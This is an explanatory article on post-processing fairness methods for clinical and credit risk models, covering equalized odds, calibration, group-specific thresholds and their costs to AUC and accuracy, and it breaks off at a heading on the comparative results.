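# Why post-processing fairness methods often cost predictive performance without reliably shrinking group disparities

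## What post-processing does to a clinical risk score

In machine learning, post-processing means changing a trained model's scores, thresholds or decisions without retraining it. Its main purpose is to spread the model's errors more evenly across groups defined by traits such as race, sex or age. In medicine, these models usually produce a risk score, a number for how likely a patient is to have or develop a condition. Hospitals use such scores to decide who gets an early blood test or a nurse's visit after discharge, so a group whose ill patients the model often misses gets less care. Much of the method's appeal is that a hospital can use it on a model that it bought and cannot alter. Researchers disagree about how much post-processing reduces accuracy and how often it closes the gaps between groups.

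### From score to treatment

Epic Systems, a US electronic health records company, supplies hospitals with a model that predicts sepsis, a response to infection that damages the body's own organs. *Patient Versus Prediction-Level Evaluation of a Dynamic Clinical Prediction Model of Sepsis* (Tuttle, Maas and colleagues, 2026) describes the model's second version, which computes a new score between 0 and 100 for each patient every 15 minutes. Each health system picks a threshold, and when a patient's score reaches or exceeds it, an alert prompts the clinician to consider starting treatment.

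The model doesn't determine where the threshold should be. Wong, Currey and colleagues (2026) report in *Multicenter Prospective Validation of an Updated Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model* that 731 hospitals were using this version in August 2025. At four health systems, they looked for the threshold that would catch 60% of sepsis cases. It was 14 at the University of Michigan and 37 at Emory Healthcare, although both had already tuned the model to their own patients.

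Clinicians respond to different risk scores in different ways, so the harm from an error depends on the score. Roy, Girmachew and Chavan (2026) compare three common uses in *KAISEN*, a proposed procedure for auditing clinical models. A high readmission score leads discharge planners to arrange early follow-up or home nursing. A sepsis alert leads to blood cultures and antibiotics. A high score for death in hospital may lead to a move to intensive care or a talk with the family about the goals of treatment. A missed readmission patient goes home without support, while a false alarm mainly uses up a nurse's time. A false alarm from the mortality score can lead to a painful conversation with the family before it is needed. Roy and colleagues conclude that an audit should start from the error that matters most for the decision at hand, which they take to be missed cases for readmission and sepsis.

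An alert also doesn't guarantee treatment. At one large health system, staff acknowledged only 13% of the alerts from Epic's sepsis model in 2023, according to the 2026 commentary *When the algorithm passes the test but fails the patient*. The usual fairness measures count flags, but two groups flagged equally could still get unequal care if clinicians respond to their flags differently.

### Counting the errors

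The true positive rate (TPR) is the share of patients with the condition whom the model flags, and the false positive rate (FPR) is the share of patients without it whom the model flags. Tuttle and colleagues tested the Epic model on 31,951 hospitalizations in the Boston area, using a threshold of 25. The model flagged 650 of the 1,049 hospitalizations with sepsis and missed 399, a TPR of 62%. Its FPR was 12.4%. Because hospitalizations without sepsis outnumbered those with it by about thirty to one, the model produced some 3,800 false alarms, about six for every true alarm.

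In a hypothetical example, groups A and B each have 1,000 patients, of whom 200 are ill. The hospital uses the same model and the same threshold for all patients. The model has a TPR of 0.80 and an FPR of 0.20 in group A, compared with a TPR of 0.70 and an FPR of 0.30 in group B.

| | Group A | Group B |
|---|---|---|
| Ill patients found | 160 | 140 |
| Ill patients missed | 40 | 60 |
| False alarms | 160 | 240 |
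| Patients rightly left alone | 640 | 560 |

Group B has 20 more missed patients and 80 more false alarms than group A. Flagged patients in B are also less likely to be ill: 140 of 380 are (37%), compared with half of the 320 flagged in A.

Suppose the hospital lowers the threshold for group B. More patients now score above it, both ill and not ill, so the TPR and the FPR rise together. The ROC curve plots the TPR on the vertical axis against the FPR on the horizontal axis, with one point for each threshold. A good model's curve climbs steeply towards the top left corner, where the model would flag every ill patient and raise no false alarms.

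The area under this curve, the AUC, is the chance that a random patient with the condition scores above a random patient without it. Suppose two ill patients have scores of 60 and 30, and five others have scores of 50, 20, 20, 10 and 5. The ill patient has the higher score in nine of the ten possible pairs, so the AUC is 0.9. Random scores would give 0.5 on average. Moving a threshold doesn't change the AUC of the scores, because the AUC depends only on their order. Corrections that alter the scores or the final decisions can change it.

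AUCs vary a good deal in practice. For the first version of Epic's sepsis model, the 2026 meta-analysis *A Systematic Review and Meta-analysis of Externally Validated Epic Clinical Decision Support* gives a pooled AUC of 0.65, compared with the 0.76 to 0.83 Epic had reported. Wong and colleagues found 0.82 to 0.92 for the second version. The AUC also depends on whether it is calculated per patient or per hour. Tuttle and colleagues got 0.86 when they took each patient's highest score and checked whether sepsis followed, but 0.62 from the same model and patients when they checked each hour's score against whether sepsis occurred within the next eight hours.

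Calibration is separate from ranking. A score is calibrated if predicted risk matches observed frequency, so that about ten of every 100 patients scored 10% have the outcome. Epic's sepsis score is not designed for this: a higher score means higher risk, but a score of 25 does not mean a 25% chance of sepsis. A model can also be calibrated overall but wrong for each group. Suppose 100 patients from group A and 100 from group B are all scored 10%, and five in A and fifteen in B are ill. The score is calibrated overall, since 20 of the 200 patients are ill, but it is double the true risk in A and two thirds of the true risk in B. Calibration matters most when a treatment guideline specifies a level of risk, as statin guidelines do.

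### Equal opportunity and equalized odds

A gap is the difference between groups in a given measure. In the invented example, the TPR and FPR gaps are both 0.10. Equal opportunity requires the TPR to be equal across groups, so that ill patients have the same chance of being flagged in every group. Equalized odds also requires the FPR to be equal.

A hospital could achieve equal opportunity by lowering the threshold for group B alone. The resulting rise in false alarms depends on the shape of B's ROC curve. If the scores of B's ill patients and of its other patients form two bell curves of equal width, lowering the threshold enough to achieve equal opportunity raises B's TPR to 0.80 and its FPR to 0.42. The hospital then finds 20 more ill patients but has 96 more false alarms. If it instead raises B's threshold until the FPR falls to A's 0.20, B's TPR drops to about 0.58, and the model misses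 24 ill patients it previously found.

No single threshold gives group B the same true and false positive rates as group A, because B's ROC curve lies below A's along its whole length. According to the textbook chapter *Post-processing Algorithms*, group-specific thresholds can reach equalized odds only where the groups' ROC curves cross. In 2016, Moritz Hardt, Eric Price and Nati Srebro published a correction that avoids this limit by making some decisions at random.

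Lowering B's threshold closes the TPR gap, which was 0.10, but widens the FPR gap from 0.10 to 0.22. Whether this counts as progress depends on the measure. Equal opportunity considers only the TPR gap, so by that measure the disparity is gone. Researchers often combine the two gaps into an "equalized odds difference", but they do it in different ways. Roy and colleagues take the larger gap, so their measure more than doubles, from 0.10 to 0.22. *Empirical Comparison of Post-processing Debiasing Methods for Machine Learning Classifiers in Healthcare* (Dang, Campello and colleagues, 2025) takes the average, which barely changes, from 0.10 to 0.11.

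Small numbers also make TPR gaps uncertain. In the Boston data, the sepsis model found 63.1% of the cases among White patients and 59.7% among Black patients, a TPR gap of 3.4 percentage points. But only 77 hospitalizations of Black patients involved sepsis, so the gap comes to fewer than three patients. Roy and colleagues point out that, in general, the number of ill patients in the smaller group limits how certain a TPR gap can be. The FPR gap, 15.3% for White patients against 6.0% for Black patients, is much more certain because it is based on thousands of hospitalizations. Tuttle and colleagues describe the model's performance as similar across racial groups, which is fair for the TPR but harder to accept for the FPR.

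### Three places to intervene

Researchers classify methods for reducing such gaps by the stage at which they act, and *AI-driven healthcare* (Chinta, Wang and colleagues, 2025), a survey of the medical literature, does the same. Pre-processing changes the training data, for instance by giving more weight to records from underrepresented patients. In-processing adds a fairness requirement to model training, for instance a cap on the difference in TPR between groups. Post-processing adjusts the model's outputs without changing the data or training.

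Some post-processing methods recalibrate the scores separately for each group, which in the calibration example above moves B's patients from 10% to 15% and A's from 10% to 5%. Others change the thresholds or the decisions themselves. *Post-processing Algorithms* explains a method that changes decisions, reject option classification, which overrides the model only when a score is close to the threshold. With the usual threshold of 0.5, the method might treat every score between 0.3 and 0.7 as uncertain. Everyone in that range from the group with fewer positive cases then gets a positive decision, and everyone from the other group gets a negative one. A patient at 0.35 may therefore be flagged while a patient at 0.65 is not.

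Post-processing is the least studied of the three families of fairness methods in medicine. The 2025 review *A scoping review and evidence gap analysis of clinical AI fairness* counted 267 papers that tried to reduce bias in clinical models. Of these, 176 changed the training, 96 changed the data and only 31 changed the outputs, with some papers doing more than one.

Post-processing is attractive mostly for practical reasons. Dang and colleagues note that pre-processing needs the raw training data, which privacy rules may put out of reach, and that in-processing means altering the learning algorithm and often retraining, which takes money, time and skill. Post-processing works on any finished model and usually needs only the scores, each patient's group and a set of past cases with known outcomes. *Toward Fairness in Machine Learning Models for Predicting Treatment Retention* (Wang, Vivas-Valencia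 and colleagues, 2026) recommends it when a vendor supplied the model, or when a hospital has already validated the model and cannot easily retrain it. The paper adds that many clinics already act on thresholds, so a changed threshold fits their existing workflow.

Most US hospitals that use predictive models get at least some of them from their electronic records supplier, so this situation is common, though not quite universal. Epic lets hospitals tune the second version of its sepsis model on their own past patients, and all four systems that Wong and colleagues studied had done so. But that tuning is meant to fit the model to the local population, not to even out errors between groups.

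Post-processing adjustments are also typically hard to explain, according to the 2022 review *Algorithmic fairness in computational medicine*. This seems truer of some methods than others. A doctor can easily understand a lower threshold for group B, but would have more trouble understanding a decision that the software reversed because the patient's score fell in an uncertain range.

### The claim and its difficulties

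The first of two criticisms of post-processing is that it lowers predictive performance. If the scores are accurate probabilities and the hospital already flags exactly those patients for whom the expected benefit of a flag outweighs the expected harm, then changing any decision makes it worse on average. *Post-processing Algorithms* applies this reasoning to reject option classification, which will generally increase the expected error. But if the score is wrong for one group, or its threshold was chosen carelessly, moving the threshold can help that group and improve the overall result too. Careless thresholds are probably not rare, given how much the right threshold for the sepsis model varied between health systems.

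The other claim is that post-processing does not reliably shrink the gaps between groups. The gaps may persist, shift from missed cases to false alarms as they did in group B, or close through levelling down, where the better-served group gets worse results and nobody gets better ones. *Clinical Algorithms and the Legacy of Race-Based Correction*, a 2025 review, rates race-specific thresholds and recalibration as a partial remedy that is often insufficient alone. *Fairness Theatre* (McConvey, Zhai and colleagues, 2026) tested six corrections on a model that predicts which students will finish college, using 168,550 records from Ontario and only methods available to the buyer of a vendor's model. The corrections shifted disparities between groups without consistently reducing them. Two favored groups that were already ahead because the researchers' code used group size to identify disadvantage.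 The study covered students rather than patients, and the group-size problem came from the implementation, but a hospital using a bought model would face much the same limits on what it could do.

There is also considerable evidence that bias mitigation can work. *Strategies for mitigating artificial intelligence bias in healthcare* (Gadhoumi, Senior and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 35 medical studies published up to November 2022, covering every stage of intervention, and found that 85% reported an effective reduction in bias. None tested its method in a real clinical setting, so the figure reflects results on stored records. Using synthetic patients, Roy and colleagues found that group-specific thresholds reduced the equalized odds difference in all 48 test runs. Recalibrating each group separately reduced it in only 19, though it gave better-calibrated scores. Both methods are post-processing,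 but a conclusion about one would be wrong for the other. Results on real patients are also mixed. Some hospitals have narrowed a gap by moving a threshold, while in other studies the gap remained after correction or closed only when errors increased for everyone.

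## The 2016 equalized odds correction and why it lowers AUC

Hardt, Price and Srebro's *Equality of Opportunity in Supervised Learning* (2016) sets out a randomized correction that gives two groups the same true and false positive rates, even when one group's ROC curve runs below the other's. *Revisiting Fairness Impossibility with Endogenous Behavior* (2026) still describes such post-processing as a standard tool, and attributes the resulting loss of information to the fairness requirement itself. This loss follows from the geometry of the ROC curves.

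### Finding a point that both groups can reach

The procedure begins with a ROC curve for each group, which the hospital draws from past cases. Take groups A and B again, each with 1,000 patients, 200 of them ill, and suppose the model outputs only yes or no. Each curve then has a single corner, at (FPR, TPR) = (0.2, 0.8) for A and (0.3, 0.7) for B, and straight lines connect that corner to (0, 0) and (1, 1). The area under the curve is 0.80 for A and 0.70 for B.

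The next step is to find every combination of TPR and FPR that a group can reach. Flagging nobody gives (0, 0), flagging everybody gives (1, 1), and following the model gives the corner. A random mix of two rules gives a point on the straight line between theirs. If the hospital follows the model for a random half of A's patients and flags none of the others, A's TPR is 0.40 and its FPR is 0.10, halfway between (0, 0) and the corner. By mixing all three rules, the hospital can reach any point between A's curve and the diagonal, where random guessing falls. It can't get above the curve, because it has no further information about which patients are ill. A model with many possible scores has a smoother curve, and mixing can also replace any dip in it with a straight line.

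Equalized odds requires both groups to have the same FPR and TPR, so that point must lie in both groups' regions. B's region lies inside A's, so the overlap is B's region. More generally, the upper edge of the overlap follows whichever group's curve is lowest at each FPR. Hardt and colleagues conclude that the group with the weakest predictions determines the performance for everyone.

The best shared point depends on how much harm each kind of error does. For a yes/no model, finding it means solving a small linear program with four unknowns, the chance of a flag for each combination of group and model output. In the example, the best point is B's own corner, (0.3, 0.7), as long as a missed case is between about 1.7 and 9.3 times as bad as a false alarm. Below that range, the least harmful rule that satisfies equalized odds flags nobody, and above it, the least harmful rule flags everybody.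 A hospital that counted both errors equally, as accuracy does, would therefore flag nobody.

B is already at the chosen point, so only A's rates have to change. The hospital follows the model for two thirds of A's patients, picked at random. It flags another sixth and doesn't flag the last sixth, whatever their scores. A's TPR becomes ⅔ × 0.8 + ⅙ = 0.70 and its FPR becomes ⅔ × 0.2 + ⅙ = 0.30. The hospital now finds 140 of A's ill patients instead of 160, and A's false alarms rise from 160 to 240. The TPR and FPR gaps between the groups are now zero, but B's results are no better than before.

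*Bias Mitigation Post-Processing for Individual and Group Fairness* (Lohia, Ramamurthy and colleagues, 2018) describes another form of the same rule, which reverses the model's decisions at random, with a separate probability for each combination of group and decision. Here those probabilities would be zero for B and one sixth for A. The hospital ignores the score for a third of A's patients, but the random choice agrees with the model half the time, so the decision changes for only a sixth of A's patients, about 167 people.

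With a continuous score, a group usually gets two thresholds. The hospital always flags patients above the upper one, never flags those below the lower one, and flags those in between with a fixed probability. A group needs only one threshold if the chosen point lies on its own ROC curve.

### What each rule cost a lender

Hardt and colleagues tested the method on 301,536 credit scores from 2003, which ranged from 300 to 850 and covered four racial groups. They counted a borrower as a defaulter if any debt went unpaid for at least 90 days during the following 18 to 24 months. Repayment is the positive outcome, so the TPR is the share of non-defaulters who qualify for a loan, and the FPR is the share of defaulters who do.

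A common cutoff for the best loans was 620, which corresponded to a default rate of 18%. Hardt and colleagues assumed a lender that breaks even at that rate. A loan to a defaulter then costs 82/18, or about 4.6, times as much as turning away a reliable borrower. They worked out the most profitable lending policy under each of five rules:

| Rule | What it requires | Share of maximum profit |
|---|---|---|
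| Maximum profit | Nothing; each race has its most profitable threshold | 100% |
| Race blind | One threshold for everyone | 99.3% |
| Equal opportunity | Equal loan rates among reliable borrowers | 92.8% |
| Equalized odds | Equal loan rates among reliable borrowers and among defaulters | 80.2% |
| Demographic parity | Equal loan rates in every race | 69.8% |

The single threshold cost the lender almost nothing, but it left reliable Black borrowers much less likely to qualify than reliable white or Asian ones. Fixing that cost 7.2% of the profit under equal opportunity and 19.8% under equalized odds. The extra cost arises for the same reason as group A's loss in the hospital example. The scores predicted default best for the white majority, and the lender can still use that accuracy under equal opportunity. Under equalized odds, its predictions for every group can be only as accurate as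 those for the group that is hardest to predict. The lender also becomes more cautious, so reliable borrowers of every race find it slightly harder to get a loan.

These percentages are for one hypothetical lender with one break-even rate. Hardt and colleagues also chose default on any account as the outcome partly because it highlights the difference between equal opportunity and equalized odds, so the size of that difference may not be typical.

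"Equality of Opportunity in Supervised Learning" also argues that the correction gives a lender an incentive to collect better data on the groups it predicts badly, because the lender loses money on poor predictions. This incentive seems much weaker for a hospital that bought its model. The hospital usually can't improve the model, and most of the harm falls on patients in group A, through missed cases and needless alarms.

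### Requiring an equal TPR only

Equal opportunity is easier to satisfy than equalized odds because it only requires the two groups to have equal true positive rates. With a continuous score, one fixed threshold per group achieves this without randomizing any decisions.

In the example, the hospital could lower B's threshold until B's TPR rises from 0.70 to A's 0.80. On the upper part of B's curve, FPR rises by 0.7 for every 0.3 gain in TPR, so B's FPR would rise by 0.23, from 0.30 to 0.53. The hospital would find 20 more ill patients in B but also wrongly flag 187 more healthy ones, and the FPR gap between the groups would grow from 0.10 to 0.33.

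With bell-shaped scores, the same step raised B's FPR only to 0.42. A continuous score still ranks the patients below the threshold, so lowering the threshold flags the more likely cases first. The yes/no model gives the same output to every patient it doesn't flag, so lowering the threshold amounts to flagging a third of them at random.

The hospital could also close the TPR gap by raising A's threshold until A's TPR falls to 0.70. This would miss 20 more ill patients in A and avoid 20 false alarms. Either change satisfies equal opportunity. With these curves, lowering B's threshold does less total harm only if a missed case is more than about five times as bad as a false alarm. Below that ratio, a program that minimizes total harm would raise A's threshold and detect fewer of A's ill patients.

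### What happens to the AUC

The effect of a correction on AUC depends on whether the AUC describes the scores or the decisions.

Group-specific thresholds don't change the AUC of the scores, because they don't change how the scores rank patients. If a study changes only the thresholds, the unchanged AUC doesn't measure how many patients in each group the hospital now misses.

Decisions have an AUC too. Call the TPR *t* and the FPR *f*, and draw one ill patient and one healthy patient at random. The ill patient comes out ahead if the rule flags only that patient, which has probability *t*(1 − *f*). The two tie if the rule flags both or neither, with probability *tf* + (1 − *t*)(1 − *f*), and a tie counts as half a win. Adding the wins and half the ties gives

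AUC = (*t* + 1 − *f*) / 2.

The AUC of the rule's yes-or-no decisions is the area under a ROC curve with a single corner. It equals the average of the TPR and the share of healthy patients the rule does not flag, which Lohia and colleagues report as balanced accuracy. Before the equalized odds correction, the rule's pooled TPR and FPR across the 2,000 patients in the example are 0.75 and 0.25, so the AUC is 0.75. After the correction, the TPR is 0.70 and the FPR is 0.30, so the AUC falls to 0.70.

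| | Ill patients found (A, B) | False alarms (A, B) | TPR gap | FPR gap | AUC of pooled decisions |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No correction | 160, 140 | 160, 240 | 0.10 | 0.10 | 0.75 |
| Equalized odds | 140, 140 | 240, 240 | 0 | 0 | 0.70 |
| Equal TPR, B's threshold lowered | 160, 160 | 160, 427 | 0 | 0.33 | 0.72 |
| Equal TPR, A's threshold raised | 140, 140 | 140, 240 | 0 | 0.13 | 0.73 |

Comparing the AUC of the original scores with the AUC of the corrected decisions overstates how much the correction lowers AUC. Suppose A's scores form two bell curves of equal width, with a threshold that gives the same TPR of 0.80 and FPR of 0.20. The AUC of those scores is 0.88, but the AUC of the yes/no decisions is 0.80 even before the correction. If the correction then lowers the decisions' AUC to 0.70, the total drop is 0.18, but 0.08 of that comes from the threshold, which the hospital needed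 anyway.

Changing a group's scores without changing their order doesn't affect that group's AUC. Adding ten points to every score in group B, or recalibrating B's scores with a steadily rising curve, leaves each ill patient in B ranked above the same healthy patients in B as before. *Receiver Operating Characteristic (ROC) Curves* (2018) lists this property among the reasons for AUC's popularity. It also means that an AUC gap between groups, such as the 0.80 against 0.70 here, remains after any correction of this kind. Random decisions close the gap by lowering A's AUC to 0.70. To raise B's AUC, the hospital would need a model that ranks B's patients better.

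Such changes can still affect the pooled AUC, because they alter how patients from one group rank against patients from the other. *The Fairness of Risk Scores Beyond Classification* (Kallus and Zhou, 2019) showed that the pooled AUC is a weighted average of the AUCs within each group and the chances that an ill patient from one group scores higher than a healthy patient from the other. In the example, an ill patient scores higher than a healthy one 80% of the time within A, 70% within B and 75% in both cross-group pairings, which averages to the pooled 0.75. Shifting B's scores can change only the two cross-group figures.

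Equal AUCs within groups can hide a gap in how the groups are ranked against each other. Kallus and Zhou trained a heart-risk score on 4,658 people from the long-running Framingham heart study, and its AUC was 0.768 within each sex. But a man who had the outcome outranked a woman who did not 79.5% of the time, while a woman who had it outranked a man who did not only 73.7% of the time. If a clinic used one list to decide whom to see first, women at risk would tend to be placed too low. Recalibrating the scores separately for each sex might help, and it would not change either AUC.

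### Patients with the same score, treated differently

Under the corrected rule, a patient in A whom the model rates as high risk has a one in six chance of not being flagged, so one patient may be flagged while another in A with the same score is not. Many people find this hard to accept in medicine, even though the groups' error rates are equal on average.

The 2016 method can leave many decisions to chance. An example in the documentation of Fairlearn, an open-source fairness toolkit, applies it to records of hospital patients with diabetes, to predict readmission with equalized odds across race. The resulting rule ignores the score for 44.5% of Asian patients, 31.1% of Hispanic patients, 10.7% of African American patients and 7.1% of white patients, and instead flags each of them at random with a probability of 51.1%. It ignores Asian patients' scores most often because their ROC curve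 is the highest, meaning the model worked best for them. The documentation warns that this is levelling down, and that a rule which treats races differently may legally count as discrimination.

Small, Sokol and colleagues (2024) returned to the credit data in *Equalised Odds Is Not Equal Individual Odds* and found two problems with choosing randomly between thresholds. First, applicants with very different risks can get the same chance of a loan, while applicants with almost the same risk can get very different chances. On the rescaled scores they used, a white applicant with a score of 25 had the same 50% chance as one with 49.5, despite being 6.6 times as likely to default. An applicant with 24.5 had no chance, despite being only 1.03 times as likely to default as the applicant with 25. Second, the chances available differ by race. Some Black applicants had a 97.2% chance, which no white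 applicant could get, and no Black applicant could get the 50% chance.

Small and colleagues replaced the fixed chance of approval between the two thresholds with one that rises smoothly with the score. The applicant scoring 49.5 was then 2.6 to 5.25 times as likely to get a loan as the applicant scoring 25, depending on the curve. Accuracy changed by at most 0.016 percentage points, and the groups' error rates stayed practically equal. This handles the sudden jumps well but doesn't reduce the larger loss in performance, because the better-predicted groups still have to come down to the lowest ROC curve.

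Lohia and colleagues used another measure of unequal treatment: the share of people whose decision would change if only their recorded group changed. On credit, income and re-offending data, the 2016 correction sometimes increased that share. This isn't surprising, since the correction deliberately applies a different rule to each group.

A hospital could refuse to make decisions by chance. *Demystifying the Optimal Fair Classifier in Multi-Class Classification* (2026) notes that some settings call for a deterministic rule, which may reduce accuracy somewhat or slightly violate the fairness requirement.

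### When the scores must also stay calibrated

The 2016 correction isn't designed to keep scores calibrated. In *On Fairness and Calibration*, Pleiss, Raghavan and colleagues (2017) looked for a correction that would. They measured errors directly on the scores, replacing a group's FPR with its average score among healthy patients, and its rate of missed cases with the average amount by which ill patients' scores fall short of 100%.

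In a calibrated group, the disease rate determines the ratio between these two errors. The scores add up to the number of ill patients, so the total shortfall among the ill equals the total score of the healthy. If 20% of a group is ill, there are four healthy patients for every ill one, so the average error among the ill is four times the average error among the healthy. If 10% is ill, it is nine times. Two calibrated groups with different disease rates can therefore match on both errors only if both errors are zero. Pleiss and colleagues used this relationship to give a simpler proof of an earlier impossibility result by Jon Kleinberg, Sendhil Mullainathan and Manish Raghavan.

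The method now usually called calibrated equalized odds equalizes only the false positive rate, the false negative rate, or one weighted sum of the two. It leaves the worse-served group's scores unchanged. In the better-served group, it replaces the scores of a random share of patients with the group's average risk. The scores stay calibrated because a random sample of the group has the same average risk as the whole group.

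The correction can require withholding scores from a large share of patients. A calibrated version of the example model would assign a risk of 50% to flagged patients in A and 6% to the others. In B, it would assign 37% and 10%, respectively. To raise A's errors to the level of B's, the hospital would have to withhold the score from 59% of A's patients and record "20%" for each of them. The AUC of A's scores would fall from 0.80 to 0.70.

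Pleiss and colleagues raise two objections to their own method. It equalizes errors only by making the model worse for one group, and it picks at random which people in that group bear the burden of worse predictions. They prove that no method can avoid the first problem as long as the scores must stay calibrated and nobody can improve the model for the worse-served group. A different method could spread the burden more evenly within the group, but it would make at least as many errors.

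Their tests on real data gave three different results. On income data, equalizing the rate of missed high earners between men and women widened the gap in false positives. On heart-disease records from 906 adults, with a missed case counted as three times as bad as a false alarm, middle-aged and older patients already had almost equal weighted error rates, so the correction changed little. This was the only one of the three tests in which the method did little harm. On re-offending scores from COMPAS, a risk tool that US courts use, the method had no solution. Matching the false-positive error of Black defendants would have required predictions for white defendants that were worse than giving them all the group average.

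### Narrowing the gap between whole curves

Equalized odds applies to one threshold per group, so a hospital that changes its threshold has to repeat the correction. *FROC* (Vummintala, Das and Gujar, 2025) instead requires the two groups' ROC curves to stay close at every threshold. The difference in FPR plus the difference in TPR may not exceed a tolerance that the user sets.

The method lowers the upper ROC curve and leaves the lower one unchanged, since correcting a finished model cannot raise a curve. It samples points along both curves and draws a diamond around each point on the lower one to mark everything within the tolerance. If the upper curve passes through a diamond, the method moves the upper curve's point to one of the crossings. If it doesn't, the method moves the point to the diamond's top or left corner, whichever loses less area under the curve. Random mixing then produces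 decisions that match the new curve.

Vummintala and colleagues prove that this loses the least AUC possible if the sampled points on the two curves line up reasonably well and the upper curve crosses no diamond more than twice. Otherwise, the curves still end up within the tolerance but may lose more AUC than necessary. They leave the case where the curves cross each other to future work.

In the hospital example, the corners (0.2, 0.8) and (0.3, 0.7) are 0.2 apart by this measure. With a tolerance of 0.1, A's corner has to move only half that distance, and by the AUC formula for decisions, A's best possible AUC is 0.75. A could reach that AUC by moving to (0.3, 0.8), which adds 80 false alarms, or to (0.2, 0.7), which adds 20 missed cases. Since the AUC is the same either way, minimizing the loss of AUC does not determine which is better for A's patients.

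The measured losses in accuracy were small. On income data, the curves for men and women were at most 0.08 apart, and bringing them within 0.05 lowered accuracy by less than 0.1%. Vummintala and colleagues report a 7 to 8% improvement in fairness across all their experiments, with at most a 2% drop in accuracy. Curves that start so close together need only a small correction, so these results are weak evidence about models with large gaps.

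Jiang and Dobriban (2025), in *Fair Classification by Direct Intervention on Operating Characteristics*, also work with the region under each group's curve and allow a tolerance. Among the randomized rules that reach the target rates, they choose the one that changes the fewest of the model's decisions. On re-offending and income data, they approximately met three fairness requirements at once, with close to the smallest possible loss of accuracy.

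### How far short a correction can fall

Hardt and colleagues proved that their correction is optimal when the scores are the best possible estimates of each patient's risk given the available information. In that case, no rule that satisfies equalized odds can beat the corrected one, even a rule built from scratch. If the scores are nearly that good, the corrected rule is nearly optimal. They add that it may still perform poorly in absolute terms, and they recommend the correction only when better data is no longer an option.

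*Learning Non-Discriminatory Predictors* (Woodworth, Gunasekar and colleagues, 2017) shows how much accuracy the correction can lose when a model's scores are poor. Suppose half of all patients are ill, a patient's group matches their illness 95% of the time, and a lab test matches it 90% of the time. The most accurate yes/no model uses the group alone. It flags everyone in one group and nobody in the other, so its TPR gap is the largest possible. The correction sees only the group and the model's output, which are identical here. It can't tell ill patients from healthy ones within a group, so the best it can do is a coin toss, which is right 50% of the time. A model that used only the lab test would have been right 90% of the time and would have satisfied equalized odds.

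The correction fails here because the yes/no output doesn't preserve the test result. If the model had reported accurate probabilities, the correction could have recovered it. But Woodworth and colleagues give a second example in which probabilities don't help, because the model may use only a few inputs and uses them on group membership. This is a concern for clinical scores that contain only a handful of variables. Woodworth and colleagues conclude that training has to account for fairness, with a correction afterwards to remove any remaining gap.

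Both examples are deliberately extreme, and few diseases correlate more strongly with group membership than with any test. They show that large losses are possible, but not that they are common. In later benchmarks, post-processing has come close to the best achievable trade-off.

Woodworth and colleagues also point out that a gap closed on past patients will almost certainly not be exactly zero on new ones. If the data contain two ill patients from one group and three from the other, the two TPRs can be equal only if both are 0 or both are 1. Larger samples reduce the problem slowly. In a population like the example's, their worst-case guarantee would require about 103,000 patients to distinguish a model with no gap from one with a gap of 0.10 correctly 95% of the time. Ordinary statistical methods need fewer patients, but with 200 ill patients in each group the standard error of the TPR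 gap is still about 0.04, close to half of the gap the hospital set out to remove.

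## Seven correction methods compared on medical and other data

Dang and colleagues tested the 2016 correction, its calibrated variant and five other post-processing methods on the same models and data. Chen, Zhang and colleagues had already compared 17 methods on eight tasks in *A Comprehensive Empirical Study of Bias Mitigation Methods for Machine Learning Classifiers* (2022), but only one of their datasets was medical and few of the methods were post-processing.

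### The data and the models

Dang and colleagues used eight real datasets. Four are medical: diabetes indicators from the US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention, heart-disease records, the Medical Expenditure Panel Survey, and depression data from UK Biobank, a large British health study. The other four are standard in fairness research and cover income, credit, re-offending and bank marketing. Each dataset records at least one protected attribute, such as race, sex or age, across which errors should be even. Pairing the datasets with their attributes gave 17 test cases, ten of them medical.

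For each case they trained a logistic regression, boosted decision trees (XGBoost) and a neural network. They used five-fold cross-validation, splitting the data into five parts and testing on each part in turn after training on the other four.

The yes/no outcomes in the medical data are split much less evenly than those in the other data. Eight of the ten medical cases fall in the study's most unbalanced category, compared with one of the seven others.

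Synthetic data let Dang and colleagues vary one property at a time. Each artificial person has two numbers, and the sign of the first determines the person's group. The first number also predicts the outcome, so about three quarters of one group have the outcome, compared with a fifth of the other. The researchers made prediction harder or easier by setting the average of the second number 2, 4 or 6 units apart between people with and without the outcome. They also varied the disadvantaged group's share of the training data from 10% to 90%.

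### The methods

Equalized odds post-processing, the 2016 correction, makes some decisions at random. Calibrated equalized odds withholds the scores of some people in the better-served group. Dang and colleagues set it to equalize missed cases.

Two other methods give each group its own threshold. Sensitivity-guided threshold adjustment picks a threshold at which the disadvantaged group's TPR matches the whole population's. The 2025 comparison takes this method from *Fairness and bias correction in machine learning for depression prediction* (Dang, Cascarano and colleagues, 2022), which covers depression models in four study populations. GSTAR (group-specific threshold adaptation) estimates how each group's scores are distributed, then looks for the thresholds that best combine few errors with a small gap between groups.

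The fairness-confusion tensor, or FACT, starts from each group's counts of true and false positives and negatives. It calculates which counts would best satisfy both accuracy and a fairness requirement, then reverses decisions to reach those counts. Multiaccuracy boost looks for patterns in the model's remaining errors and corrects the predictions over several rounds. It is the only one of the seven that doesn't require data on which group a person belongs to.

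The last method is reject option classification, which Faisal Kamiran and colleagues published in 2012. It overrides the model only inside a band around the threshold, where it flags everyone in the disadvantaged group and nobody in the other. *Impact on bias mitigation algorithms to variations in inferred sensitive attribute uncertainty* gives the example of a band from 0.45 to 0.55 around a threshold of 0.5. To choose the band, a hospital tries several on past cases, measures the gap that remains after each, and keeps the one that works best. Dang and colleagues used the TPR gap to guide this search.

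This rule is another way of setting group-specific thresholds. With a band of 0.4 to 0.6, it adds flags only for the disadvantaged group's patients between 0.4 and 0.5, and removes them only for the other group's patients between 0.5 and 0.6. It is therefore the same as a threshold of 0.4 for the disadvantaged group and 0.6 for the other, with no randomization.

Suppose groups A and B each have 200 ill patients, B is the disadvantaged group, and the scores are accurate probabilities. In B, 40 patients score between 0.4 and 0.5, and 18 of them are ill. In A, 40 patients score between 0.5 and 0.6, and 22 of them are ill. The correction flags the 40 patients in B, which catches 18 more ill patients but adds 22 false alarms. It stops flagging the 40 patients in A, which misses 22 more ill patients but avoids 18 false alarms. B's TPR rises by 9 percentage points and A's falls by 11, which is enough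 to close a TPR gap of 20 points.

The hospital has changed 80 decisions and made only eight more errors. Near the threshold the model does little better than chance, so reversing its decisions there adds few errors. Reversing 80 decisions about patients scored 0.8 would have added 48. A correction that works near the threshold therefore usually adds fewer errors than one that overrides scores at random. But more than half of the narrowing in this example comes from A's losses, and the hospital now finds four fewer ill patients overall.

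### Changes in performance and in the gaps

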